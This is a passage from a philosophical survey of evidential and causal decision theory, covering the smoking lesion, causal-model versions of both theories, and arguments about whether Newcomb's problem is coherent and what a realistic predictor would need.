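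Stern also argues, in *The Chances of Choices*, that an agent with "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about something causally downstream of its intervention, need not regard the intervention as independent of the things it doesn't affect. Suppose an agent knows that it will develop a cough, and that people develop this cough if and only if they smoke or have the lesion. If the agent abstains, it must have the lesion. If it smokes, smoking explains the cough, and the probability of the lesion is still one half. Cutting the arrow into Smoking doesn't remove this connection between the choice and the lesion.

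Stern's remedy for the problem of the two populations is to go back to Lewis's formula and let each dependency hypothesis K be a causal model:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(O | do(A) & K) · u(O)]

Here O is an outcome, described fully enough to include the pleasure of smoking. The weight P(K) is one half for each population, whichever act the agent considers. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (10 − 90) + 0.5 × (10 − 10) = −40, and abstaining is worth −50.

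Schwarz argues that once we use this formula, we no longer need the "do". In Newcomb's problem, we can count "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two causal models. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each, even if the agent conditions on its act in the ordinary way. The same approach works for the lesion problem if the lesion is present in one model and absent in the other. CDT recommends smoking because the weights it uses for the models don't change with the act, whether or not the act is uncaused.

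Glymour and Meek's factual question, whether a choice is an effect of its causes or an intervention, matters a great deal to EDT, which usually agrees with CDT when it treats acts as interventions. It matters much less to a causal theorist of Lewis's kind, who gives the same advice whatever the answer. So the two camps do disagree about a norm, namely whether an agent should count the evidence its act provides about things it can't influence. Neither theory requires an uncaused choice, which weakens the charge that the lesion story is incoherent because it makes smoking both an effect and a choice.

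The charge is harder to dismiss when the causes determine the act. Suppose everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did. CDT would still calculate the value of abstaining partly from the case in which the agent has the lesion and abstains, even though the agent knows this never happens. CDT also uses such cases to evaluate Suzie's bets. Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that CDT goes wrong because it considers only an act's effects and never its causes.

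Causal theorists have not settled on a reply. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers a dilemma that Adam Elga posed for CDT under determinism. Her answer relies partly on decision dependence, meaning that CDT's assessment of an act can shift as the agent becomes more or less likely to perform it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, concedes that Ahmed's examples support EDT but holds that Newcomb's problem supports CDT, and proposes a third theory. This theory evaluates an act by the probability of a good outcome in the possible worlds where the agent performs the act and everything causally unaffected by the decision is as it actually is. If a deterministic past rules out one of the acts, there may be no such world for that act. This problem does not arise with the standard lesion statistics, because each combination of lesion and act occurs.

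### Adding the agent's rule to the diagram

The three-variable diagram leaves out the agent's beliefs and decision rule. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes adding both. He replaces the arrows with equations, in which each variable is a function of the variables that point to it and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. In his extended model of the smoking lesion, whether a person smokes depends on the lesion, their decision theory D, their model of the world M, and an error term.

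D and M fully determine the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT, so Sjölander concludes that the lesion can affect smoking only if some people follow neither theory. This is essentially Demski's objection, derived from the equations. The conclusion holds when the diagram has no arrow from the lesion to D or M. Sjölander allows such arrows, and with them the lesion can affect smoking by changing what people believe or which theory they follow. His definitions exclude slips, which are another way for the lesion to affect smoking.

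Sjölander also wants an objective measure of how well a theory performs. He imagines a policymaker who can make everyone follow the same theory, and asks which theory would give the population the highest average utility. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. In the lesion story, the average utility is −40 if everyone follows CDT and smokes, compared with −50 if everyone follows EDT and abstains.

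The comparison depends heavily on the assumption about correct beliefs, which gives EDT agents statistics from before the policymaker changed everyone's theory. Those statistics are out of date after the change. With accurate figures and equal error rates, EDT agents would smoke too, and the two theories would tie. Sjölander acknowledges "a touch of circularity" in the assumption. He replies that an agent has its beliefs before it acts, and the facts may then turn out to agree with them. In the lesion story, however, the facts do not agree with the EDT agents' beliefs.

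He proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, under which agents maximise their own expected utility instead of the population's average. It does best by his measure, but only if each agent is assumed to know exactly what each act would bring it, in which case the agent doesn't need statistics about smokers.

For Newcomb's problem, his model includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if the policymaker switched everyone from EDT to CDT. With the usual prizes, and a predictor accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, a population of CDT agents does better only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor that relied on age, sex and education might not change its forecasts after the switch, while one that could measure brain activity might adjust them completely. Both could have been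 right 99% of the time so far. The predictor's record is therefore enough for EDT to recommend an act, but not enough to settle which population would do better.

MacDermott and colleagues give every variable in a causal diagram a second variable, its "mechanism", which determines how the original responds to the variables that point to it. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule has an arrow to the choice and another to the mechanism behind the prediction. EDT conditions on the choice, which is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction. CDT cuts the arrow from the rule to the choice. Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule, so both the choice and the prediction change. If a model leaves out the rule, "intervening on what the agent does" can mean intervening on either the choice or the rule, which have different consequences.

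MacDermott and colleagues also ask when a problem with a predictor is well defined. They hold that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on its decision. If the prediction depended on the decision and the agent saw it before choosing, the diagram would contain a loop. They mention the smoking lesion only in passing, as a problem that philosophers consider "questionably well-defined". To draw that problem as a diagram with mechanisms, one would have to decide whether the lesion's arrow ends at the agent's rule or bypasses it, and the usual story doesn't specify which.

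### The case for leaving a computer alone

Vassend's objection to EDT involves neither lesions nor predictors. In Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, the agent owns a computer that works most of the time but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and the agent has no technical skill. It should obviously leave the computer alone, and Vassend thinks it can work this out from two claims without knowing any exact probabilities:

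1. Leaving the computer alone makes no difference to how probable it is that the computer works.
2. Tampering with it makes that less probable.

He illustrates the claims with a simple system. Suppose a machine's workload is light or heavy, equally often, and the machine adjusts its fan to match, succeeding 90% of the time. The machine works if the fan matches the load and freezes otherwise. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the load to the fan, and from both the load and the fan to whether the machine works. Left alone, the machine works 90% of the time. If the agent fixes the fan at the low setting, it cuts the arrow from the load to the fan, and the machine works only when the load is light, which is half the time. If the agent fixes the fan at the high setting, the machine works only when the load is heavy, which is also half the time.

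*Seeing* that the fan is low leaves the probability that the machine works at 0.9. An agent that confused seeing the fan low with setting it low would think that tampering did no harm. A careful EDT agent avoids this mistake because it conditions on having set the fan itself.

Vassend objects that such an agent still can't accept both claims. He takes the first claim to mean, in EDT, that P(works | leave alone) = P(works), and the second to mean that P(works | tamper) is below P(works). But P(works) is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the agent is to perform each act, so if one of them equals the average, the others can't all be below it. Suppose the agent gives itself a 20% chance of tampering. Then P(works) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and leaving the machine alone raises the probability to 0.9. Conditioning on further background factors doesn't help,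 so Vassend thinks the argument also defeats refined versions of EDT like Eells's. CDT avoids this difficulty because it can compare the undisturbed system with the system after an intervention.

His proof has a gap. He assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to agents' acts would fit their other beliefs, not that agents make such an assignment. One that gives probability 1 to leaving the machine alone does fit. P(works) is then 0.9, and both claims are true. The contradiction follows only if tampering has a positive probability.

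An evidentialist can give a better answer, one that doesn't depend on this gap, by giving up the first claim as Vassend formulates it. A reviewer suggested this to him, since EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone if doing so raises the probability that it works. Vassend replies that the agent could then no longer base the prior probability that the computer works on its record. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, he thinks it natural for the agent to give it a 2/3 chance of getting through the next week, without first considering what they will do.

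But that record comes from weeks in which nobody tampered with the computer. It is evidence for P(works | leave alone), which an EDT agent can set to 2/3. Whichever decision theory it follows, an agent that thinks it might tamper *should* be slightly less confident that the computer will get through the week. The agent also doesn't need exact figures to make the inference Vassend wants to preserve. It can reason that the computer will probably go on as before if left alone and would probably do worse after amateur repairs. In doing so, it compares two conditional probabilities without using the unconditional one.

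Vassend considers a version of EDT that adds the agent's act to the diagram, and agrees that it ranks the acts correctly. He objects that it needs two probability distributions, one for the undisturbed system and one for the system with the agent included, and that only causal reasoning motivates keeping both. But in his own equations, conditioning the second distribution on the agent leaving the system alone gives the first, so an agent that has the second already has the first.

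Vassend's remaining objection is that if EDT agents may use causal reasoning to arrive at their conditional probabilities, EDT can be made to agree with CDT in every case, for example by stipulating that P(cancer | smoking) equals P(cancer | do(smoking)). An evidentialist can answer that an agent's probabilities have to fit its evidence. If the agent has good evidence that the predictor is right 99% of the time about people exactly like itself, it can't stipulate the correlation away, and EDT and CDT still disagree. Vassend's argument has force against evidentialists who hope to do without causal beliefs. Someone who has never seen an amateur repair, for example, has no frequencies to rely on, and expects it to end badly because of what they know about how machines work.

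## Arguments that Newcomb's problem is ill-formed

One-boxers and two-boxers agree that Newcomb's problem has a right answer. A third group, the "no-boxers", think it has none. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, divide this group into people who think the problem determines neither answer and people who think it determines both. Graham Priest takes the second view, calling the problem a "rational dilemma" in which an agent ought to take one box and also ought to take both. If he is right, the story may be coherent and the fault lies in our principles of choice. Most no-boxers think the story is at fault, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

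### What the predictor's record leaves open

The mildest complaint is that the story is underspecified. Isaac Levi made it early, and Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, is the usual reference. In the version that Schmidtz and Wright use, the predictor has been right 90% of the time, which could mean that 90% of its forecasts of each kind came true. Here is a record of that sort for a million players:

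| | Took one box | Took both |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of one box | 90 | 10 |
| Forecast of both | 99,990 | 899,910 |

This predictor rarely forecasts one-boxing. Of the 100,080 people who took one box, only 90 found a million dollars in it. With the usual prizes, an EDT agent that uses these frequencies calculates

V(one box) = (90/100,080) × 1,000,000 ≈ 899

V(both) = (10/899,920) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 ≈ 1,011

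so it takes both boxes. If the predictor had instead forecast one-boxing half the time, with 90% of each kind of forecast again coming true, the probability of the million would be 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given both. One-boxing would then be worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, but EDT's advice is different.

The figure is even less informative if it covers all forecasts together. In a population where 90% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 90% of the time without any skill, and it never puts anything in the opaque box.

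Describing the agent's confidence instead of the predictor's record does not help either. In the version that Maitzen and Wilson quote from Richmond Campbell, the agent is "practically certain that the Predictor will be right this time". Suppose an agent gives itself a 0.5% chance of taking one box. It can be 99% sure that the forecast is right and still assign any probability from 0 to 1 to getting the million, conditional on taking one box. Taking one box is so unlikely that the predictor's accuracy in that case hardly affects the agent's overall confidence.

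The clause "whichever act the agent chooses" closes these gaps. Levi's complaint is therefore a good reason to distrust careless statements of the problem, but not careful ones.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem has a different gap, because the two standard answers presuppose different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and arrows like the one for the smoking lesion. They use a version of game theory in which the players set the probabilities in a net. One answer might assume that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given the choice, so an agent that makes one-boxing more likely also makes the million more likely. The other might assume that the forecast has a fixed probability and the agent's choice is independent of it, so the agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

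This may explain how some people reach their answers, but not how causal theorists like Lewis do. They accept the conditional probabilities but refuse to weight the outcomes by them, so specifying the net wouldn't change their minds.

### Looking for a story that could be true

A more serious charge is that nothing could make the predictor reliable without violating another condition of the problem. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, describes a "seer" who has correctly predicted the choice of everyone who has played so far. According to Maitzen and Wilson, he argues that any conceivable explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the problem's structure incoherent.

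The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* illustrates several explanations with diagrams modelled on Mackie's. White squares are events open to the player's rational deliberation, black squares are events that are not, and arrows are causal connections. In one explanation, the predictor always puts the million in the box and removes it through a hidden trapdoor if the player takes the $1,000. Both theories then recommend one-boxing, because taking the $1,000 costs the player a million dollars. But this isn't Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box are not settled before the choice. Backward causation would also lead both theories to recommend one-boxing.

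The predictor might instead make people do what it forecast, say by hypnotising them. The contents of the boxes are then settled in advance, but the player cannot deliberate about the choice, so advice is useless. Or the predictor might have been lucky, in which case the player has no reason to expect it to be right again.

The remaining possibility is that some earlier state of the player, such as a disposition, influences both the forecast and the choice. This satisfies every explicit condition of the problem, since the box is already full or empty, the choice has no effect on it, and the predictor's success is no accident. The only ground for calling it incoherent is that a choice with such a cause isn't really open. But neither EDT nor CDT requires choices to be uncaused. If Mackie's conclusion is meant to cover this case, it needs a stricter view of choice than either theory does. Whether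 anyone could predict people so well is a separate question.

### Jeffrey gives up the problem

Jeffrey's doubts were about the agent's point of view. In 1983 he described Newcomb's problem as "a secular, sci-fi successor to the problems of predestination", and he tried to deal with it using ratifiability. By 2004 he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, quotes Jeffrey's comparison of Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase "on which an unbroken ascent takes you back where you started". Such a staircase could not be built, although each step looks possible.

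His reason was that the agent has too much evidence of the correlation between its act and the contents of the box to see the act as a free choice. He had earlier said something similar about the smoker who might have a bad gene, whose case he called a "quasi-decision problem". Someone who regards an act as a mere symptom is waiting to find out what they will do, so a theory of choice cannot guide them.

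If Jeffrey was right, Newcomb's problem is not a counterexample to the theory he founded. But his reason applies only when the evidence is overwhelming, and EDT and CDT disagree even when it is much weaker, such as when the predictor is right 51% of the time. People can still choose when an acquaintance can guess their choices slightly better than chance. To remove the disagreement, Jeffrey would have had to show that even this weak evidence prevents an agent from deciding.

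Phyllis McKay raised a related doubt in 2004. As Slezak reports, she thought the predictor's record so extraordinary that it "undermines your belief that your choice can have no causal influence" on the box, and might lead you to suspect clever cheating. If so, the story undermines itself, because the predictor's record is evidence against the stipulation that your choice has no causal influence. An agent who suspects that the contents can be changed after the choice, say through a trapdoor, has a causal reason to take one box. The argument is strong for a predictor that has never been wrong in thousands of trials and weak for one that is right 51% of the time. Slezak doesn't accept it even for the perfect predictor, because he thinks McKay is not free to rewrite the story.

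### The comparison with the Liar

Slezak thinks that Jeffrey's comparison with the staircase can be made exact. On his view the problem is neither obscure nor incomplete. It is paradoxical in the same way as the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. He sets out the choice as follows:

1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
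2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

The conclusion is a contradiction, but the first line is not part of Newcomb's problem. The problem doesn't require the agent to do the opposite of what the predictor expects, and the prizes give it no reason to. If the predictor expects two-boxing, an agent that takes only one box leaves with nothing. A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever the prediction is, and an EDT agent takes one box because it expects the prediction to match.

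The first line describes Death in Damascus much better, since the traveller there wants to be wherever Death does not expect her. Even so, she can without contradiction want to avoid an excellent predictor and usually fail. A contradiction would arise only if a rule guaranteed a mismatch and the predictor guaranteed a match, because no machine could satisfy both descriptions.

Slezak also describes the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma played against oneself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by "defecting" whatever the other does, but both do better if both "cooperate" than if both defect. Suppose each player can take or leave $1,000, and gets $1 million if the other player leaves theirs. Taking the $1,000 is defecting, and each player's prizes are the same as in Newcomb's problem. If the players are exact duplicates, the other player's choice has the same role as the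 predictor's prediction. In Slezak's account, an agent working out the predictor's move has to consider its own choice, which is the question it started with.

This reasoning is circular, but it need not end in a contradiction, because EDT and CDT each have a stable answer. Suppose one of the duplicates follows EDT and assumes that both will leave the $1,000. It expects a million dollars and sees no reason to change its mind, since it thinks that taking the $1,000 would mean that its duplicate took it too. If it follows CDT instead, it can assume that both will take the $1,000, and it again has no reason to change its mind.

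Slezak's proposal to run the problem in a laboratory raises a further difficulty for him. He cites research in which electrical activity in a subject's brain began about 400 milliseconds before the subject's conscious decision. A computer could detect this activity and fill the box, or leave it empty, before the subject "makes the decision". He says that this would present the subject with exactly the same choice problem. If so, the problem's clauses can all be true together, since the subject can pick one box or both and the experimenter can pay without any contradiction.

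His objection to ordinary common-cause explanations also seems too strong. He argues that if the predictor relies on an earlier brain state, the agent might still depart from what that state indicated, and a reliable predictor would have anticipated that. But his own predictor is right only 95% of the time, so some agents do depart from what was predicted, and the rest either don't try to or don't succeed. The predictor can be reliable as long as such departures are rare.

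Haim Gaifman devised a puzzle in 1983 that is much closer to the Liar than Newcomb's problem is. Adam is to play checkers for a stake of $100, and his opponent promises him $1,000 if he plays irrationally. Losing on purpose would normally be irrational, but it looks rational if it earns the larger sum. But if losing is rational, it doesn't earn the $1,000, so Adam might as well play to win. Playing to win now looks irrational, and so might earn the $1,000 after all. The prize depends on whether the act is rational, which is what Adam is trying to find out. In Newcomb's problem the prize depends on which act the predictor forecast, so the agent can know what it would receive without knowing whether one-boxing is rational.

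Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle that forbids cycles in choices, and discusses cycles in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. He models the principle on those that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid the logical paradoxes, such as Russell's ban on defining a thing by reference to a collection that includes it. The principle restricts what agents may predict about their own choices. But an agent can follow such a restriction and still ask what each act would be evidence for.

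### A regress in the description

Maitzen and Wilson make the most radical claim, that nobody understands Newcomb's problem. They begin with someone who sees the two boxes but doesn't believe that their contents depend on a prediction. This person should obviously take both, so they are not yet facing Newcomb's problem. To face it, they must also believe that a predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take.

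Maitzen and Wilson argue that a description of Newcomb's problem must specify the circumstances in which the predictor expects the person to choose. These can't be circumstances in which taking both boxes is obviously right, so they must be ones in which the person believes that a predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take. But the circumstances of that forecast choice must then be specified too, and each answer raises the same question again. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a complete description would be infinitely long, so no one could understand it.

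They consider stopping the regress by letting "how many boxes you will take" simply mean "two boxes". The person then believes that the predictor has forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, so taking both is again obviously right and the problem loses its interest. They claim that the phrase must either mean this or stand for the longer description.

But the phrase doesn't have to do either. A man who steps on a hospital scale can believe that it has recorded how much he weighs without having any figure in mind. "How much he weighs" identifies a number but doesn't mean that number. The phrase about the agent's choice doesn't need a list of circumstances either, because it concerns a single event. If the agent is going to choose at noon, the predictor has forecast what the agent will do at noon. The circumstances include the agent's beliefs at noon and the weather, but the agent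 doesn't need to list them all to know which event the forecast is about. Maitzen and Wilson reject the answer "those circumstances" because it doesn't say what the circumstances are. But the agent only has to identify them, which it can do because it is in them.

Suppose we insist that the description mention itself. It can still be finite. Take the equation

x = 1 + x/2

In the equation x = 1 + x/2, we can keep replacing the x on the right with 1 + x/2, which gives 1 + 1/2 + x/4, then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + x/8, and so on without end. Yet the equation is short, we can understand it, and its only solution is 2. A situation has the same form if an agent in it faces two boxes and believes that a predictor has forecast its act *in that very situation*. We can expand the description forever, but we don't need to do so to understand it.

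Descriptions of common knowledge work in the same way. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The list is infinite, but we can replace it with a finite condition C:

C = everyone knows both the fact and that C holds

Maitzen and Wilson describe common knowledge in a single sentence and say that it generates a regress. They are unsure whether this makes every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible, so they would have to explain why the regress they find in Newcomb's problem is worse.

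Some conditions that refer to themselves can't be met. No number satisfies x = x + 1, and no ordinary truth value suits the Liar. Maitzen and Wilson cite the Liar as a sentence that looks comprehensible but arguably isn't. Slezak replies that it troubles us because we do understand it, and he considers their regress a symptom of a familiar circularity. We can test whether Newcomb's problem is like x = x + 1 by looking for a situation that meets its description. The box can be full or empty, and the agent can take one box or both, which gives four cases. In each case, the agent can believe that the predictor has forecast its present act and be unable to see into the box. All four cases can occur if the predictor is fallible, and two can if it is infallible.

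Their argument also has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a friend writes down a guess about what you will order for dinner and tells you that she has done so. You then order while believing that she has guessed what you will order in circumstances where you believe that she has guessed what you will order, and so on. If the regress makes Newcomb's problem incomprehensible, it also makes this case incomprehensible, but we plainly can understand this case.

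Maitzen and Wilson answer a similar objection that uses a harder example. The objection is that people seem to understand the idea of an omniscient God who foreknows what they will do, even though belief in such a God leads to the same regress. Maitzen and Wilson reply that they don't claim to understand omniscient foreknowledge, and that the idea is at least as controversial as Newcomb's problem. This is a reasonable reply to the objection about God, but it doesn't address the example of the friend at dinner.

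Another objection is that game theory is circular in any case. It defines a rational player as one who chooses the best strategy on the assumption that her opponent is rational, and it defines the opponent's rationality in the same way. One reply is that such a definition would be useless, because nobody could understand it without already knowing what "rational" means. This seems right, but game theorists don't need the definition. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only her own. That condition doesn't use the word "rational", and anyone can check it against a table of payoffs. In the game with the $1,000, each player gets $1,000 more by taking the money than by leaving it, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it.

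Maitzen and Wilson also find a regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their premises are that player A's payoff depends on whether player B cooperates, and that any player cooperates only if she believes her opponent will cooperate. They infer that A's payoff depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on forever. The inference is invalid. As they point out, the second premise is true even if no rational player ever cooperates. But in that case B defects whatever she believes, so both premises are true and yet A's payoff doesn't depend on B's beliefs.

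### Probabilities given an act the agent would not perform

The remaining objection Maitzen and Wilson consider is that the problem doesn't need a prediction. It only needs an agent that finds the million very probable given one-boxing and very improbable given two-boxing, and that doesn't think its act affects what is in the box. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer produces the same conflict without any predictor.

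Their first answer is that such a strange set of beliefs needs a motive, which the predictor supplies. They cite as evidence that some people who sympathise with one-boxing have no sympathy for giving up smoking in the gene case. Nozick conceded that one-boxing isn't obviously wrong, but called giving up the symptom "perfectly wild". These reactions show what people find persuasive. Evidence can still justify believing in a correlation without any explanation of it, although an agent would usually want to know the cause.

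Their second answer is a new regress, which starts from the fact that P(million | one box) is undefined if the agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rational agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero unless it accepts that the million is very probable given one-boxing.
2. It can accept this only if the conditional probability is defined.
3. The conditional probability is defined only if the agent gives one-boxing a probability above zero.
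4. By step 1, it does so only if it already accepts that the million is very probable given one-boxing.

The argument shows that two states of mind depend on each other, but not that an agent can't have both. Suppose an undecided agent gives each act a probability of 0.5, and gives each combination of an act and a correct forecast of it a probability of 0.495. The probability of the million given one-boxing is then 0.495/0.5, or 0.99. This probability is well defined and high, and the agent gives one-boxing a positive probability, so every requirement in the argument is satisfied.

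Maitzen and Wilson could answer that a rational agent could never get into this state, because it would have to start by assigning one-boxing a probability of zero. But an agent that has only just heard the story hasn't yet worked out what to do, so it has no reason to start with that probability. It can also learn the correlation from other people's choices. If 99% of past one-boxers found the million and 99% of past two-boxers didn't, the agent has evidence for both conditional probabilities before it forms any opinion about its own choice.

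Undefined probabilities do cause trouble once an agent is certain what it will do. Whether it is certain of taking one box or both, the other option has no defined value. This difficulty affects every decision an EDT agent makes, including whether to study for an exam, so it isn't specific to Newcomb's problem. It concerns whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own acts at all, and what it means for an agent to suppose that it will do something it is sure it won't do.

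Maitzen and Wilson also find their original regress in Horgan's version of the lesion story, in which the gene inclines people to smoke "when confronted with the present decision problem". If they were right, this would help EDT by ruling out a version designed to avoid the tickle defence. But the word "present" identifies the problem well enough, just as "at noon" does, so the version has to be judged on other grounds.

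In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Simon Burgess, a two-boxer, also defends the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Priest. He compares it to the toxin puzzle, in which somebody offers you a large sum for *intending* tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. In both cases, a disposition or intention earns the prize before the act. People have argued for decades about whether to drink the toxin, but they seem to understand the offer.

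### Four things the agent is supposed to know

A recent argument needs neither an infinite description nor a claim about causes. Thiago Coelho (2026), in *Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, a blog post, argues that the problem can't arise as a decision problem even if predictors are possible. He says that four assumptions can't all be true:

1. The agent knows that the predictor is accurate.
2. The agent knows that it will do whatever it judges best.
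3. The agent knows which act it judges best.
4. The agent doesn't know what the predictor forecast.

Let C be the agent's choice, O the act it judges best, and F the forecast. The agent knows that F = C by the first assumption and that C = O by the second, so it knows that F = O. It also knows what O is by the third assumption, so it can work out F, which contradicts the fourth. This part of the argument is valid for any agent that draws simple inferences, whichever act it judges best.

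Coelho tries to show why this matters with a further step. If the agent judges one-boxing best, it can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the million is in the box. But then, he says, two-boxing seems best again. If the agent judges two-boxing best, it infers that the box is empty, and two-boxing still seems best.

The added step relies on dominance. The agent treats the million as fixed whichever act it considers, and sees that taking both boxes adds $1,000. A CDT agent reasons this way, but it would judge two-boxing best from the start, infer that the opaque box is probably empty, and have no reason to reconsider. An EDT agent judges one-boxing best and doesn't take the added step. Coelho's wavering agent uses EDT to judge one-boxing best and then switches to CDT to reconsider.

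We can check this with the usual numbers. Suppose an EDT agent is 99.9% sure that it will take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent chooses. The agent's probability for the million is

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.989

The agent is nearly certain that the million is there because it expects to take one box. It can't keep that confidence while supposing that it takes both. On that supposition, the probability of the million is still only 0.01, so two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000 and one-boxing $990,000. Similarly, someone who expects to arrive by nine because she is taking the train doesn't assume that she would also arrive by nine if she walked.

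If the agent had looked into the box, its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. So the step from a known forecast to taking both boxes is correct under EDT if the agent has seen the forecast's result, but not if it has inferred the forecast from its own choice. Coelho treats these two ways of knowing the forecast as the same.

This also affects the fourth assumption. Newcomb's problem rules out seeing into the opaque box, but not working out what is probably there. If we require only that the agent hasn't seen the contents, all the clauses are consistent. Coelho considers dropping each of his assumptions in turn, and thinks none of the resulting situations is truly Newcomb's problem. But an agent that infers the forecast from its decision still has a choice between the same prizes, and EDT and CDT still disagree about what it should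 choose.

At the start of deliberation, the agent doesn't know which act it will judge best, so the third assumption is false. By the end it may know, and then the fourth is false. The agent can go from not knowing the forecast to being able to infer it without its situation ever being contradictory. Similarly, someone starting a long addition doesn't know the total, although the numbers already determine it.

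The argument does rule out a version of the problem in which the agent knows its own decision rule, has finished deliberating and still has no idea what is in the box. That description undermines itself, because the agent can infer the contents with a confidence that depends on the predictor's accuracy. Removing the added stipulation resolves the conflict and doesn't change what either theory recommends.

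A harder case arises when the predictor is infallible and the agent is completely certain of both this and its own choice. If the agent is certain that it will take one box, it is also certain that the million is there, and it gives two-boxing a probability of zero. Jeffrey's formula then leaves the value of two-boxing undefined, so EDT can't compare the acts. CDT can still compare them, but only by considering a case the agent is certain will not happen, in which it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the agent has even a one-in-a-million doubt about what it will do, EDT can compare the acts again, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 against $1,000,000 for one-boxing.

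## What a predictor would have to be

An infallible predictor causes trouble for EDT once the agent is certain of its own choice, but the dispute over Newcomb's problem doesn't need an infallible predictor, or even a very good one. Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever act the agent chooses. With the usual prizes,

V(one box) = 1,000,000R

V(both) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

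EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.5005, since 2,000,000R must be more than 1,001,000. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, R would have to be above 0.55. CDT recommends taking both boxes at any R. At R = 0.6, EDT values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy, and thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb himself did not insist on a perfect predictor.

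Many philosophers still regard the problem as science fiction. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote that a version with a 90% accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person". José Luis Bermúdez challenged people who take the problem seriously to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the required probabilities. The statistician Radford Neal takes up this challenge in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). His predictor must be right with probability R about one-boxers and about two-boxers. The agent must also assign probability R to a correct forecast given either act *and everything else the agent knows*. This second condition is much harder to satisfy than the first.

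### Predicting from categories

Neal's predictor examines people in one room, fills the boxes, and then lets them deliberate in another room for as long as they like. It sorts them into categories using ordinary facts, such as education, height or brain volume, and knows how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, scaled here to a thousand people, there are two categories:

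| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 40 | 760 |
| Category B | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the people in A, it correctly predicts about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

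The predictor can't find out the frequencies by asking people what they would do, because they may act differently when the money is real. Neal therefore has it deceive a sample of people into believing that they face a predictor with some stated accuracy, and watch what they choose. If it can't achieve that accuracy given their choices, it tries a lower figure on new people, until it finds one it can achieve. People may choose differently when they hear a different figure, so the predictor might never find a figure above 50.05% that it can achieve. Neal thinks that unlikely but accepts that it is an empirical question.

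A small experiment gives him some support. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took only one box. The program didn't exist, and the stakes were about a dollar. But they found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The rule would probably be less accurate with new people, as Neal notes, since they chose it using these 40, but its accuracy could be a good deal lower and still exceed 50.05%.

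### What the agent must not know

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show whose predictor, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant, who is one, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty, because she knows how philosophy students choose. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends taking both. The same applies to anyone who knows that they belong to category B and that the predictor always forecasts one-boxing for that category.

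Someone who doesn't know their category, however, probably belongs to B if they take one box, and the probability of the million is then 0.77. This ignorance is plausible if the categories depend on something like a gene variant. A person might also know their category but not how people in it tend to choose, in which case their own choice is evidence about the others and so about the forecast. Neal calculates the probability such a person should give to a correct forecast by a predictor that is right 70% of the time. If the categories are equally large and the person initially has the same expectations about both, it is exactly 0.7. If one category contains 80% of people, it is about 0.72 for members of that category and 0.63 for members of the other.

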